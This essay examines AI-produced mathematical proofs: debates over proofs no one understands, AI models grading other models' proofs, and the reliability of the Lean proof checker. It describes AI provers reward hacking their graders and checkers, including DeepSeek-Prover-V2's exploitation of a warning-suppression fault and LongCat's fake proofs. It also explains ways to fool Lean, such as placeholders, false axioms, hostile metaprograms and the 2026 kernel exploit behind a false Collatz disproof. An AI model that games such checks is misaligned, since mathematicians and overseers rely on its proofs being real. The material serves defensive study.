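Bessis argues that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. His example is Theorem 0.5 of one of his own preprints. Once he had set up the preliminaries, guessing the exact statement and proving it were both easy. The hard part was inventing the definitions that made such a statement possible, and those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly needed new concepts. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for theorems and get the concepts as well, but AI systems can now win the reward without supplying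 the concepts.

Bessis concludes that an unintelligible proof adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even if it is correct. His example is Math Inc.'s formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which is 200,000 lines long and has no clear structure that others could build on. Volunteers had spent years on a formalization meant for reuse, and Math Inc.'s announcement took away most of the credit they could hope for. Bessis expects two bodies of formal mathematics to develop, Mathlib and a "Mathslop" of results known to be true through proofs that nobody has understood. He grants that the second may have considerable value, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such proofs add nothing. The mathematician Terence Tao made a milder version of the argument, observing that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack the "penumbra of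 additional insight" that people generate while they work (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

In his essay in Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman argues that accepting a theorem on Lean's authority is not the same as knowing it. To know that OpenAI's results are true, he says, he would have to study them and convince himself. He follows Descartes, who would accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. He also borrows an example from Bessis, in which a person tries to imagine a straight line that meets a circle at three points, fails, and comes away convinced that it can meet the circle at no more than two. A certificate would supply the same fact without the attempt. Friedman thinks mathematicians develop their intuition through years of such attempts, and recalls that his teachers challenged his claims even when they probably didn't doubt them. He finds Lean's mechanized skepticism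 "an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism".

This is a persuasive account of how people become good mathematicians, but it is too strict as a standard for belief, since mathematicians rely on many theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Thurston recalled being suspicious of this habit as a graduate student, until he found that someone could always explain the proof if he asked.

*When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) argues that the purpose of a formal system is to separate validity from understanding. How much people lose by this separation depends on what they want the result for. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses Tao's thought experiment about an AI-produced cancer treatment that has a formal certificate and a successful clinical trial, but that no human understands. Critics answered that a patient with advanced cancer would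 of course take it. A mathematician hoping to prove the next theorem, however, needs to understand the ideas in the proof.

### When the author is a machine

All these arguments date from a time when every proof had a human author. Tanswell and Berg think a machine's proof is harder to check than a human one. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for its mistakes. Some studies of refereeing suggest that mathematicians often judge a proof by its overall strategy, though eye-tracking evidence suggests that they do read line by line. Either way, mathematicians assume that a competent author writing in good faith got the routine parts right. A language model can make mistakes anywhere, including in passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style encourages readers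 to relax. Tanswell and Berg add that better models may make this worse, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. They wrote in 2025, and today's models probably make fewer silly mistakes, so the problem of staying alert now matters more.

A polished paper used to be decent evidence that a competent person had spent months on it, and journal editors could use this to decide which papers to send to referees. In October 2025 Buzzard warned that journals were already receiving plausible papers written by machines, so good prose no longer shows that anyone competent has thought about the argument.

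Voevodsky's reputation protected his errors from scrutiny, but it also gave him a reason to correct them in public. An AI system has no career to damage. A company does have a name to protect, but it spreads the risk over hundreds of papers, and Friedman notes that OpenAI's list only "OpenAI" as author. As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company choose one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts any reasonable abstract for its meetings. The proposal is sensible and would cost the company little. At present, a reader who wants to know why a proof takes a strange step has little information, since only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

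The number of papers may be the hardest problem for those who want experts to read everything. Thurston estimated that specialists need a few hours, or perhaps days, to understand a paper of 15 or 20 pages in their own subfield. At one paper a day, one reader would need about three working years to read OpenAI's 722 papers, and no one specializes in all seventeen branches they cover.

As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, although many good questions remained. He blamed papers that outsiders found hard to learn from and the lack of credit left for anyone else. A proof checker would help with part of this problem today, because experts who know that a paper is correct can read it for its ideas instead of looking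 for mistakes. But it would not give them a reason to stay in a field where a machine is likely to prove the next theorem first.

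## The case for informal proofs graded by other AI models

There are too few experts to read every proof that AI systems now write, and Lean can check only what someone has expressed in its language. A third approach leaves the proofs in prose and has AI models check them. Its supporters argue that these checks can be accurate enough to rely on for many purposes, even if they are less certain than Lean's, and that they are available where expert review and Lean are not.

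One argument for using AI models as graders is the number of proofs that need grading. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Olympiad-level proofs in plain prose. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and they used another model to grade these 1,024 proofs before training could continue.

A model grader also needs no formal library. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) defended informal proofs on the grounds that formal systems could not yet even express the questions of interest at most research frontiers. That argument, made early in the year, has since lost some of its force. By September Anthropic had a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof ran to 129 pages of advanced number theory. But someone still has to write any missing definitions before a proof can be checked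 formally, while a model can start grading an informal proof immediately.

Informal grading can extend beyond mathematics because a grader can read any argument written in words. Qu and colleagues say their method applies wherever someone can write down what a good answer should contain, and other researchers already train models this way on medical and scientific questions.

### Training a grader

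Developers long trained AI models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore set out to train a model that grades whole proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They reasoned that people can find faults in a proof without knowing a correct one, and that a proof is more likely to be valid if many serious attempts to find a fault in it fail. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem in a similar way, except that the checks are made by human readers instead of repeated runs of a model.

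To train a model to grade proofs, DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained the grader by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. For each proof, the grader wrote a report listing the faults it found and giving a score. If the report followed the required format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the grader's.

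This reward has a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0 because its third step fails, a grader that overlooks that step, invents a fault in the fifth and also gives 0 earns the full reward. To close the loophole, experts scored the quality of the grader's reports, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that inventing faults reduced the reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied those quality figures, so part of the gain may reflect the grader learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better reports.

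Qu and colleagues built their grader more cheaply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a much smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied it. One scheme awards 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. Such a scheme is hard to write for an open problem, because nobody knows what steps the solution will take. DeepSeek's grader avoids this difficulty by using the same general instructions for every problem.

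### Rewarding a prover for admitting faults

DeepSeek next trained a prover, the model that writes the proofs, using the grader's scores as its reward. When the researchers had the prover write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find faults. To encourage honest self-assessment, they changed the reward to 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. That mark is high only if the prover's score for its own proof agrees with the grader's and the meta-verifier judges the self-assessment sound.

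The formula gives these rewards when the meta-verifier awards full marks:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (complete) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem earns more by admitting it, and one that can repair a fault earns more still by doing so. But the first column records the grader's opinion, which may be wrong. If a proof has a fatal gap that the grader misses, a prover that reports the gap and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof complete can earn 1.00. The formula therefore penalizes only the cheating that the grader catches, although DeepSeek's prompt tells the prover, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

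The grader therefore has to improve as the prover does. DeepSeek trained the grader on the prover's newest and most difficult proofs. To label each proof, the grader examined it many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every reported fault. If the vote upheld enough of the harshest reports, the proof received the score those reports gave. If it upheld no reported fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

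The final model both writes and grades proofs. On the hardest problems it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 assessments of each, then revises the best proofs to address the reported faults. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 assessments. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human scored 90. So in these contests, at least, the model had learned to prove theorems, not just to write proofs that its grader would accept.

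### Generate, criticize, revise

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems. A generator writes a solution and a verifier looks for flaws. In Google DeepMind's (2026) flowchart, an approved solution becomes the output and one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser. The process continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

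Feng and colleagues built Aletheia this way because they had noticed that a model often recognizes a flaw it overlooked while writing an argument, but only when it sees the finished argument without the long record of its own thinking. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that the long record may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion, making it look probable.

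The verifier also lets Aletheia return no answer. On an internal PhD-level test, it answered fewer than 60% of the exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, because mathematicians have limited time for checking. But most of the answers the verifier let through on open Erdős problems were wrong. Aletheia also tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whatever way makes it easiest to answer, and a verifier built on the same model may well accept that interpretation.

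Newer systems have since overtaken both. In May, Google presented *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a workbench in which a coordinating agent divides a project among parallel agents while a mathematician directs the work. The best recent comparison comes from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose human solutions are still unpublished. In October, thirty expert reviewers graded five systems on ten such problems, and a wrong answer scored less than no answer. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models inside ProofCouncil, solved seven when given the problems directly. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's.

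A more elaborate system does not always solve more problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), MerLean, another system built partly on Astra, solved only four of the ten problems. Anthropic's Siege submitted five answers, three of them correct, and declined to submit the other five. With ten problems, differences of one or two mean little, but Siege's two wrong answers show that a system that often abstains can still be wrong.

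### Learning to persuade the grader

The most serious objection is that a prover trained against a grader learns whatever raises its score, which may include ways of hiding errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem in a toy task, where a model must replace every symbol in a string but the checker compares only the last pair. A wrong answer that ends correctly therefore earns the same reward as a correct one.

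*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the harm from training against a flawed checker, using a task that also had an exact checker. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features that produced them. Training against the exact checker for 150 steps raised its true score from 0.731 to 0.871. In a second run, the researchers trained it against a flawed checker that tested whether the important features were present but ignored superfluous ones. The model learned to cite more features. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.974, which would have made this look like the better run, but its true score fell to 0.692.

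The same thing happens with proofs. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a prover trained on the verdicts of models that predict whether Lean will accept a formal proof. Because Lean can check the same proofs, the models' errors could be measured. By step 250 of training, one weak grader was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs and another 99.6%.

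One reply is to use better graders, and the evidence partly supports it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong grader on medical and scientific questions. The strong grader's scores stayed close to a reference panel's throughout training, but the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the points that this grader newly credited. Another reply is to combine the grader with an exact check. *VeriGate* (2026) found that a model trained on scores from a grader that judges each step quickly raised those scores while its answers hardly improved. It proposed using a check of the final answer to control when the step scores count. This works only for problems with a known answer, which a new theorem doesn't have.

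Supporters can fairly point out that provers exploit Lean-based rewards too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a prover earned credit for fake proofs by adding custom commands and definitions that the reward program allowed. The developers wrote a stricter program to inspect the proofs, resumed training from an earlier point, and largely stopped the cheating. This was possible because the loophole was in ordinary code, which a person can read and correct. A model grader's weaknesses are spread through billions of parameters. Retraining may remove the weaknesses that the prover has already exploited, but nobody can list the others.

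*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives a related reason to use outside checkers such as Lean. They separate the model from the evidence used to score it, so the model can't simply confirm its own beliefs. The checker may still be testing for the wrong thing.

### Shared blind spots and missing certificates

DeepSeek's 64 assessments all come from the same model that wrote the proof. Repetition helps if the misses are independent. A grader that overlooks a certain error 90% of the time would then miss it in all 64 assessments only about once in 850 cases. If the model never recognizes that kind of error, it will approve the proof however many times it assesses it, and readers can't tell from a unanimous verdict which case applies.

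The usual remedy is to mix models from different developers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models among ProofCouncil's components. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes a similar manual process, in which he gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. He then reads the argument critically himself. Another risk is that the other models may be weaker than the prover. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a smaller model accepted 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that a larger one had been told to defend.

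Idrissi's habit suggests that a grader's objections are easier to check than its approval. A reader can look at the step an objection names and decide whether the objection is right, but approval means only that the grader found no errors. Lean's approval comes with a proof term that a skeptic can check with a different program. DeepSeek has released its model, so a skeptic can rerun the grader, but this would only repeat the same assessment. To check the approval independently, the skeptic would have to read the proof, which is at least written in a language for people.

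### Prose first, then Lean

Some developers use both methods. A model writes the proof in prose, because it can explore ideas quickly that way, and an AI system then formalizes the results that matter. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes an example from plasma physics, in which Gemini wrote the prose proof and Anthropic's Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. When Claude found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, two Anthropic mathematicians examined the prose paper while another employee worked with Claude on a formal version.

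Machine-checking a proof as well as having models grade it adds a check that eloquent writing cannot influence and that does not share the models' blind spots about logical inference. A skeptic can also recheck the formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prose.

The translation can also fail when the proof is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that checks people's prose proofs by converting them to Lean. The system passed very few bad proofs, but it also marked 11 of the 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct as containing an error, and another 4 as incomplete. Passing a formal check is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than failing one is that it is wrong.

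If a question is easy to state formally, a developer may not need a grader. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent searching directly for Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent, which alternated between a model's attempts and Lean's responses, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Grading is most useful before formalization, when a developer has hundreds of prose proofs and must decide which are worth the expense. Confidence in the proofs left in prose then depends on how reliable their human or machine readers are.

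## Can the proof checker be wrong or be fooled?

Lean can report success on a file that does not prove its theorem. Sometimes the kernel accepts a proof term that it should have rejected. In other cases the kernel works correctly, and the problem is in what the author gave it or in the software around it. The simplest of these cases use only features that Lean's designers provided for honest users.

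### What a successful build leaves open

Lean builds this file without an error, although both theorems state that 2 equals 3:

```lean
theorem claim_one : 2 = 3 := by
  sorry

axiom shortcut : 2 = 3

theorem claim_two : 2 = 3 := shortcut
```

Mathematicians use `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, so that they can sketch a long argument and fill in the parts later. Lean prints a warning when it reaches `claim_one`, but not when it reaches a later theorem that relies on `claim_one`. According to the Lean Language Reference, the later theorem still gets the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem. Someone who looks only at the last theorem of a long project could miss the gap.

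An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof because the author asks it to. Lean prints no warning about an axiom like `shortcut`, since people sometimes have good reasons to add one. But an AI prover may find a bad axiom and use it. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, the researcher Jason Rute recalled that a prover from one of his own papers had found a false axiom, which nobody had taken care to check for.

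An axiom audit exposes both problems. The command `#print axioms claim_one` makes Lean trace everything the theorem depends on and list the axioms it finds. For `claim_one` the list contains `sorryAx`, the axiom behind every placeholder, and for `claim_two` it contains `shortcut`. A finished theorem should normally list no more than these three:

| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal |
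| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, an author may pick one, even without a rule for choosing it |
| `Quot.sound` | If an author forms a new type by treating related things as the same, related things become equal in it, as 1 and 13 do on a twelve-hour clock |

Lean's documentation describes these three as important parts of how people do mathematics in Lean. Any other entry makes the theorem conditional on something the reader has to judge.

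One kind of extra entry appears in an axiom audit when a proof runs compiled machine code and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is much faster than having the kernel do the computation, but it is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with Lean's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a case where they disagreed. If a program asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. This made the same text both empty and not empty, and with that contradiction, a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with check marks. An axiom audit listed a fourth axiom, which revealed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers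 fully repaired the fault within five days.

An axiom audit is less reassuring if it happens after the author's code has run. A Lean project can define new notation and programs to process it, and Lean runs those programs during the build. As *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains, an author can use them to change what `theorem` does, replace the program that reads the source code, or write files to the user's disk. Much of this has honest uses. For example, Lean's own documentation system switches to a different reader for its special syntax. But a hostile author could make `theorem` do nothing, and Lean would then accept any "proof" that followed.

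The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's code without protection can compromise the computer, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". It recommends checking any proof that may be malicious with comparator, a tool that builds the code in a sandbox and checks the exported proof outside the sandbox.

### Faults in the kernel

Comparator cannot help if every kernel it runs accepts a bad proof term. A fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that people had found very few of them in Lean over many years. Paulson writes that researchers have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous one tomorrow. In 2026, discoveries in Lean and elsewhere rose sharply for a short time because AI models had become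 good at looking for such bugs.

On July 22 Lean's developers released a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A kernel must reject any definition that contains a stray variable, such as an x that no "for all x" introduces. Lean's kernel did this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. A hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could use this gap to make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* notes that such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The fault did not affect people who used comparator.

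The next fault was more serious, and it became public in a more dramatic way.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the Collatz conjecture false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Kumar's file contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

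Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the fault as issue 14576. According to Leo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Breitner reviewed and improved the fix, and patched versions of Lean followed.

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as the type of trees in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. To process this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type. It copies the contents of the list type into the auxiliary type, substitutes "tree" for the list's element type, and checks the result.

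Suppose the author uses a list type that also takes a number as a label, and the list's contents don't use that label. De Moura calls such an unused parameter a phantom. The kernel's copy leaves out the label, and the kernel checks only the copy, so the label goes unchecked. An author could supply a label that wasn't a number, or an expression that made no sense, and the kernel would accept the definition with that label still in it. The author could then construct a proof of a false statement. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too.

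Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered this fault, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the label and rejects a bad one before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's file bypassed that part by using a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura therefore describes the fault as a mistake in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. But unlike Hulin's fault, this one also got past comparator. The bad definition was part of the exported proof, so building the file in a sandbox did not remove it.

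A week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, had also accepted the file. Nanoda did check the label, so it did not share the fault in Lean's kernel. Its fault involved projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a larger object, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of the object, and that version of nanoda did not verify the name. Kumar's file put a bad projection where Lean's kernel did not check, and nanoda checked it but wrongly approved it.

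Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault earlier, and Bailey's current version already included the fix, which was made a week before the kernel bug was reported. In the excerpts skybrian posted, de Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both faults were found at around the same time because strong enough models had become available. On the day the kernel bug was fixed, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

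The episode was a demonstration, not an attempt at fraud. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's Claude, could see the cheat, and Kumar used the fault "cheekily" to launch his company, which relies on a verified checker he helped to write. The episode still shows that an AI-assisted author could get a false proof through two separately written programs, which many people would have considered very unlikely.

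The developers then went through the kernel looking for similar problems. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, the release notes for the August version, lists twelve changes to improve the kernel's soundness and robustness. Five of them repair soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth repairs a possible one. Most of the rest add checks as a precaution. Only two of the five faults affected people using comparator with Lean's kernel alone. One was the Collatz fault. In the other, the way a type's universe was written could keep the kernel from recognizing that the type might belong to `Prop`.

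### Have AI provers cheated without being asked?

Kumar's model had a human collaborator who wanted to exploit Lean. A model might also do so on its own, to avoid the work of finding a real proof. In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had so far seen agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when someone explicitly asked them to, and he dismissed some apparent exceptions as publicity stunts.

Breitner follows Lean's faults closely, so his observation is good evidence. But some provers had already received credit for proofs that did not exist, by exploiting weaknesses outside the kernel. In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that the checking software accepted and 0 for one it rejected. The company announced that the model had solved 49 Putnam competition problems, far more than any earlier system.

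In the thread that Jiang had opened to discuss the result, Wang Jingting noticed that the two example proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's report didn't seem to prove anything substantial. Both used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for theorems that might help. Rute remarked that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Another participant rechecked the model's solutions to miniF2F, a collection of contest problems, in Lean and found nothing wrong. Five minutes later someone else pointed out an incomplete proof among them. The recheck had missed it because it used the same old version of Lean as DeepSeek, and that version gave no warning.

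Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why. When `apply?` cannot finish a proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder. In Lean 4.9.0, it also marked the placeholder as already reported to the user, although Lean had reported nothing. If the proof then contained a certain kind of mistake about universes, Lean stopped processing the theorem and, because of the mark, did not report the mistake. The build finished without errors or warnings, but the theorem was missing from it.

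Lean's kernel never received the proof, and nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else, so Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a bad user interface bug and not a soundness bug. That distinction is correct, but it did not protect DeepSeek, whose software looked only for error messages. Rute thought that even an axiom audit would have shown nothing suspicious. The simplest remedy was to check, after the build, that the theorem existed. Morrison and Rob Lewis demonstrated this with a program Lewis had written to mark students' homework, which reported that the submission lacked the required theorem.

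*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three DeepSeek proofs that relied on this fault, one from miniF2F and two from the Putnam set. The smaller of DeepSeek's two models wrote both Putnam proofs. DeepSeek had noticed that this model often used functions for the sizes of infinite sets, even on problems about finite ones, and presented this as a skill it had discovered in training. Zhu found that one such function also triggered the fault.

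The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. Zhu thought it had come across the fault by generating proofs at random on a very large scale. In each round of training, DeepSeek's system wrote 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and any habit that earned rewards became more common. GasStationManager (2025) concludes in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that a model will find any flaw in its proof checker if it explores enough. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) classifies the case as reward hacking, in which a system exploits patterns in its reward instead of doing the intended task.

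Three proofs are a small sample, but a later system cheated on a much larger scale. The fake proofs of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* made its success rate shoot up around the 80th step of training. After retraining it from that step with a stricter program to inspect its proofs, the developers had the cheating model and the retrained one prove the same 1,024 statements:

| Proofs that passed | Cheating model | Retrained model |
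|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted the code | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem was also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter program also found no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The third test showed that more than two thirds of the cheating model's accepted proofs were fake, although the first two tests had suggested that it had almost mastered its task. On that third test, it also proved far fewer statements than the model that couldn't benefit from cheating. Some proofs in the last row could still contain tricks that the stricter program didn't recognize.

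These cases are compatible with Breitner's observation, because the provers were not trying to find a fault in Lean's kernel. They varied their proofs, and training rewarded the variations that got past weak software. A similar process could find a fault in the kernel if developers rewarded a model for proofs that only the kernel had checked. This may already have happened. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether the company found all of them by looking or some turned up when a model cheated during training.

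### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

The kernel faults of 2026 hardly matter for an author trying to write a valid proof. Someone had to bypass the part of Lean that reads source code, then give the kernel a definition that made no sense, to trigger the fault behind the Collatz file. A confused mathematician is more likely to cite a lemma whose conditions don't hold, or to prove p where the argument needs q, and the kernel routinely rejects such mistakes. Even an interface fault like the one in 2025 does little harm to an honest author, who would soon find that they couldn't use the missing theorem.

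Lean stores the complete proof term, so a repaired kernel can also recheck old proofs. When someone discovers a fault, readers can use some computing time to rerun past proofs and find out which results to believe. Proofs that AI systems wrote before August 2026 are worth rechecking for this reason.

An author who searches for faults in the checker needs only one and can keep trying, while the developers have to find them all. A long record without errors is weaker evidence that the checker will withstand such an author, because it comes mostly from people who weren't looking for faults. The repairs made in the summer of 2026 removed real faults, but nobody knows how many remain. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that trained provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is too strong as a prediction about every loophole, but it is a sensible assumption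 for anyone designing a reward.

Someone who finds a fault may also be caught exploiting it. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. Max wins if a flawed proof of a significant result passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max argues that companies will keep training models on Lean because it gives clear rewards, and that models trained this way consistently cheat.

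Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that people will find more soundness bugs and that some model will exploit one. He bets against Max because a fake proof has to look normal under every kind of inspection, and Lean offers many. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from Kumar's file as source code and reads it back into Lean, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program can apply this test to every definition in a project. Thomas also points out that the commands for changing Lean's behavior are distinctive, so a text search will often find them. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since language models can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

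Thomas's argument is convincing for a famous result, because it would attract many skilled people with a strong reason to be suspicious. It is weaker for an ordinary theorem, because his tests work only if someone runs them, and a false result among hundreds of routine ones might not interest anyone enough to test it.

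## Does checking the same proof with several programs help?

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers written by different people in different languages. Lean's developers still recommend checking a doubtful proof with several programs, and they now ship five with Lean. How much the extra programs help depends mainly on whether they share faults and whether the proof's author looked for those faults.

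### From source code to inert data

The programs can give useful answers only if the author's code is kept away from them, which a tool called Comparator does. The organization that develops Lean built it for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems.

Someone who wants a theorem proved first writes a challenge file. For the theorem about even numbers, it would contain this:

```lean
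import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := sorry
```

The placeholder marks where the proof belongs. An AI system, or anyone else, then submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. Code in the sandbox can read the disk but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
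2. In a second, stricter sandbox, an export program turns the result into a text file of definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. Every definition behind the challenge's theorem must be identical in the solution.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user permits.
6. It replays the solution, which means that one or more kernels check every exported definition and proof term from scratch.

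Suppose a hostile author redefines `Even` so that it holds for every integer. The theorem looks the same in both source files, but the exports differ, so the fourth step detects the change. Hostile programs in the solution also do not run during the final check, because the export contains only data. The export format is verbose. In Breitner's (2026) forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson mentioned that a one-line fact about addition takes up 572 lines when exported with everything it depends on.

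Lean's developers guarantee the result under six assumptions:

1. The user controls or trusts the build settings and everything the challenge file imports.
2. The user has not already compiled the solution or another hostile file, which could have altered the challenge.
3. The user has installed the sandbox and export programs.
4. The sandbox works, and the solution cannot escape from it.
5. The Lean kernel is correct or, if the user adds nanoda, at least one of the two is.
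6. The user does not run comparator from an account with special privileges.

The fourth is a real concern, because the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference adds that Lean's logic must be sound, comparator must work correctly, and the challenge file must contain no mistakes.

A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, and then comparator guarantees less. Suppose a solver must supply a proposition P and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when P is. The intended answer for P is "true" or "false", but comparator will also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, users should therefore have a person or another tool review every definition a solver fills in.

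### Thirty-six checkers

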